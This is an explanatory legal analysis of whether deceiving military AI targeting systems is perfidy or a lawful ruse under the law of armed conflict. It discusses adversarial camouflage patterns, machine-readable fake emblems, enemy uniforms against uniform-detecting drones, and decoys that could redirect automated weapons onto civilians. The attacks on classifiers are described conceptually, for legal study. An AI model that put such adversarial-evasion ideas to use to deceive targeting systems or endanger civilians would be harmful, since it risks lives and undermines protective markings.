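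Whether deceit breaks article 37 depends partly on its result. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that the article does not cover deceit that only destroys a building or a car. Dressing as a farmer to get past a drone does not break it if nobody is harmed, but using the same disguise to approach enemy troops and shoot them does. Article 44 also requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Those who do not even carry their weapons openly can lose the right to be prisoners of war if the enemy captures them during that time.

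Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent, the flag of truce and the United Nations emblem, whether or not anyone is hurt. Article 39 prohibits using the uniforms and insignia of neutral states. It also prohibits using enemy uniforms and insignia during attacks or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations".

### A striped truck and a truck that software reads as a car

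Zebra stripes on a truck are a lawful ruse because they do not suggest that the law protects the truck. According to Henderson and colleagues, armies may leave their land vehicles unmarked but may not use false markings. White paint would become a legal problem if a crew used it to imitate an aid agency's vans. Price (2020), in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, explains that a soldier may blend into a man-made background such as a city, but may not hide in a crowd by pretending to be a civilian.

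It is harder to classify a computed pattern that makes a model label a truck "civilian car" while anyone watching the video sees a truck. If the truck only delivers fuel, the deceit itself kills, injures or captures nobody, so article 37 probably does not apply. If an armoured vehicle uses the same pattern to approach enemy soldiers and open fire, article 37's application depends on whether a machine's mistake can count as an adversary's confidence.

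A pattern's legality may also depend on which label its designer wanted the model to assign. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024, International Review of the Red Cross) separates patterns designed to produce a protected label from those designed only to avoid a label such as "soldier". An intent to abuse the law would be easier to establish for the first kind.

Research on vehicles includes both kinds. Løkken and colleagues trained their program to make classifiers label a frigate as civilian. Suryanto and colleagues' ACTIVE pattern lowers the score of every box on a car, whatever its class, so it is not designed to produce a protected label. An enemy's model might still label an ACTIVE-painted truck "bus", but the crew would not know. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik notes that the evader sees only that a pattern works, not which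 label caused the machine not to fire.

### A red cross painted for a machine

Some drones might be programmed not to attack anything that carries a red cross. A crew that paints one on an ammunition truck to exploit this breaks article 38, even if it hopes only software will see the emblem. If the crew then uses the protection to attack and kill people, it also risks prosecution for a war crime.

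The law is less clear when only a machine would recognise the emblem. Price describes an "adversarial sticker" that an autonomous weapon would identify as a red cross but a person would not. Price suggests expanding the rule on emblems to cover images meant to look like an emblem to a machine, which implies that the present rule may not cover them.

A false red cross may not even work. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the US company Vals AI tested 14 AI systems on an AI-generated picture and found that leading systems flagged medical personnel and ambulances as targets. A test on one artificial picture does not show how a drone's detector would behave, but it is a reason to doubt that even a genuine emblem would stop software from flagging its bearer as a target.

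Real medics are also harder to identify with thermal cameras, because a painted cross hardly shows in a thermal image. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024), by researchers mostly at Germany's armed forces university in Hamburg, considers emblems for autonomous warfare that would work across several frequency ranges. A more readable emblem would be easier for an enemy to copy, so it would depend even more on article 38.

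### An enemy uniform worn to fool a classifier

A Russian commander with the call sign Balu said in August 2026 that Russian drones near Lyman were using AI to pick out Ukrainian uniforms, according to RT's *Командир Балу* (2026). He had reasons to exaggerate when speaking to Russian state media, but if such drones exist, a Ukrainian soldier might get past one by wearing a Russian uniform.

Article 39 would prohibit wearing an enemy uniform during an attack or to protect a military operation. It restricts the use of the uniform itself, whether or not a person is deceived, so it applies even when the disguise is meant for a classifier. The enemy uniform is therefore a simpler legal case than the computed pattern, although it may be a much cruder disguise.

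The law on wearing enemy uniforms was once less certain. In December 1944, German commandos led by Otto Skorzeny went behind American lines in American uniforms. A US military court acquitted Skorzeny in 1947, and lawyers still dispute how much the acquittal proves. According to a legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the use of enemy uniforms in combat is restricted because soldiers must be able to tell friend from foe.

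The law could treat a machine-readable recognition code differently from insignia. Price notes that armies may use an enemy's passwords and countersigns, because each side is expected to guard its own. If drones spare vehicles that display a secret, frequently changed pattern, that pattern works partly like a password and partly like an insignia. A court could find copying it lawful or unlawful, depending on whether it treated the pattern as a password or as an insignia.

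### Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine can have the "confidence" that perfidy betrays. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 guide to the law of cyber warfare, discusses malware that poses as a civilian manufacturer's update and kills an enemy official through a pacemaker. Most of the experts involved thought this would be perfidy, although the malware deceived only the device. The others thought that confidence requires a human.

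Price agrees with the minority, because Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something and computers do not have beliefs. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that the ban exists so that enemies can trust each other's offers to surrender or negotiate, and so that soldiers who spare civilians are not killed as a result, not so that armies can trust their own software.

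Price also sets out the strongest objection to this view. Killing someone with malware in a pacemaker update is perfidy if the owner has to approve the update, because the attack deceives a person, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically, even though the owner dies either way. Price accepts that this seems arbitrary and answers that the wrong lies in the deception, since the law already allows attacks on these officials.

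In 2024 Kwik also preferred the view that article 37 refers to a human, because machines only execute their programming. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that under current understandings it was very difficult, if not impossible, to deceive an AI in the sense of article 37.

In June 2026 Kwik and Velenczei joined Samuel White, a military law researcher, in arguing the opposite. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the software has "relied" on the signal in the legally relevant sense, because the signal caused it to do what the law requires.

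Their main reason is that the more faithfully an army programs its weapons to spare protected people, the easier it becomes for an enemy to exploit that restraint. They call this a compliance paradox. If the law allowed such exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore signs of protection, and real medics and civilians would suffer.

This is a good argument about what the rule should achieve, but it does not fully answer Price's point about the wording, especially in criminal cases, where courts usually read definitions narrowly. It also covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because the three lawyers limit their definition to deliberate deception that simulates protected status and leads to human harm. The definition could cover an armoured vehicle that was disguised as a civilian car to deceive a drone and then used to kill enemy soldiers, but it would not cover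 a supply truck that merely escaped using the same disguise.

The disagreement matters less when the software informs a person. If a Hornet operator cancels a strike because the on-screen prompt reads "civilian car", the pattern has deceived a human, and Kwik thinks it is easier to argue that this is perfidy. But the pattern has not deceived an operator who looks at the picture and sees a truck.

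### Who is responsible when a weapon hits something else

Kwik's article is mainly about countermeasures that redirect violence towards civilians. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled "rifle" with about 90 percent confidence. Kwik later imagined an army handing out such turtles at a market in an occupied town so that the occupier's automated guns would shoot the villagers who carried them home.

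Normally, the side that fires a weapon is the attacker, even if the enemy tricks it into missing. The attacker must check that targets are military, take precautions to spare civilians and call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. Kwik argues that these duties can shift to the side that designed the deception, depending on what it intended or could foresee.

| What the evader tries to do | Is the evader attacking, according to Kwik? |
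|---|---|
| Make the weapon hit its own side | Yes |
| Make the weapon hit civilians | Yes |
| Make the weapon waste shots on anything else | Yes, if the evader can foresee harm |
| Make the weapon overlook the evader | Usually not |
| Make the weapon less accurate in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

Most of the paint, clothing and covers that soldiers use against drones belong in the fourth row. Kwik considers the added risk to civilians small, because the weapon becomes less likely to fire. (A drone that overlooks a striped truck may still fly on and attack something else on a road that civilians share.)

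RAND's digital patches, which filled pictures with false boxes, are closer to the third row. An army could lay similar patches beside a road to draw drones away from its trucks. These would be an ordinary decoy in an empty field, but if they were next to a row of houses, the army could foresee that some drones would hit the houses. On Kwik's view, it would then have to weigh that harm as if it were making the attack itself. Kwik gives an example of such a diversion from the Second World War, when false British intelligence led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake.

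How much an evader can foresee depends on what they know about the weapon. Ukraine read the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone and learned that it looks for propane tanks. An army with that knowledge can predict fairly well where the drone will go if a decoy fails, but a truck crew that has never seen the enemy's software can predict very little.

Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide by legal experts. Under the manual, responsibility passes to someone who takes control of a weapon or intends it to strike indiscriminately, but not to someone who merely foresees that it will. Kwik would hold that person responsible too, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect a deceptive pattern before the weapon fires.

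In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal service, sees a strong argument that a defender who takes complete control of a missile and uses it against the enemy becomes the attacker. He thinks it may be difficult to call it an attack if the defender only deflects the missile without choosing a new target. He describes these thoughts as preliminary and expects many cases in between to be hard to decide.

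Kwik's approach protects civilians better when an army knows that its decoys will endanger them, but Boothby's is easier to apply to a crew that does not know how a model will react to its paint. Under either approach, the evader must take constant care to spare civilians, and the drone's owner must monitor its weapons and stop using them if they become unreliable.

Intent would be hard to prove after a strike. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technical features of the pattern and asks weapon owners to keep records. An attack drone's explosion may destroy much of the evidence, unless the drone has transmitted its video.

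A pattern could also make software report dozens of civilians around an ammunition store, so that the enemy calls off a strike to avoid excessive harm. Using real civilians in this way is illegal human shielding. Kwik is inclined to think that faking civilians is different, because it puts nobody in danger, but accepts there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

### Recognition by one's own side

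Soldiers also need their own side to recognise them, and the markings they use for this can conflict with camouflage. In July 1943, Allied gunners at sea and ashore in Sicily shot down 23 American transport planes carrying paratroopers. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies painted broad black and white stripes on their aircraft so that their own gunners would hold fire. These stripes resembled those on the Russian trucks but had the opposite purpose, and they worked only because the gunners knew what they meant.

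Markings can fail even when people see them. British vehicles in Iraq in 2003 carried bright orange identification panels. Near Basra, two American A-10 pilots saw the orange, mistook it for rockets, and attacked, killing a British soldier. A detector trained on few pictures of vehicles with panels could make a similar mistake, because it would not have learned to associate orange with friendly vehicles.

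A marking that friendly drones can read from several hundred metres is usually visible to enemy drones too. The "Z" on Russian vehicles helps Russian troops recognise them, but Geert De Cubber called it an obvious cue for Ukrainian software. Thermal identification panels have the same weakness, because any thermal camera with enough pixels can see the cold patch they make on a warm vehicle. A radio transponder needs no visible marking, but its signal can reveal the vehicle's position, and cheap drones may not carry a receiver.

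A computed pattern may also hide a truck from its own side's software, especially if both armies built their software from the same public detector. A drone that attacks only vehicles it identifies as enemy might overlook the truck, which would protect it. But a drone that attacks every vehicle it doesn't recognise as friendly might detect the truck, miss its identification marking, and attack it. A commander who relies on software to follow convoys could also lose track of the truck.

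Frequent repainting makes it harder for friendly software to recognise a unit's vehicles. Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of a unit's 40 trucks in familiar paint and 60 percent in new paint, and takes eight days to learn each new pattern. It then misses 2 trucks in familiar paint and 16 in new paint. If the unit repaints every 32 days, the software misses an average of 5.5 trucks at any time. Repainting every 16 days raises the average to 9.

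An army can shorten the delay by photographing its trucks and updating its drones before the trucks leave. But each updated drone carries a model that recognises the new pattern, and an enemy who captures one could use it to find the trucks. The army also has to warn soldiers who do not rely on software, including allied units and men with shotguns along the road.

Captured vehicles add to the confusion. Henderson and colleagues cite a commentary under which soldiers must remove the enemy's national markings before using a captured vehicle, but may use an unmarked or camouflaged one immediately. Ukrainian soldiers could therefore drive a captured striped truck after removing its "Z", but they would probably want to repaint it, since their own drones may have learned to attack striped vehicles.

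Soldiers or software told to hold fire whenever they are unsure may let an enemy attack through. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at the Tower 22 base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that US forces may have mistaken it for one of their own drones returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).
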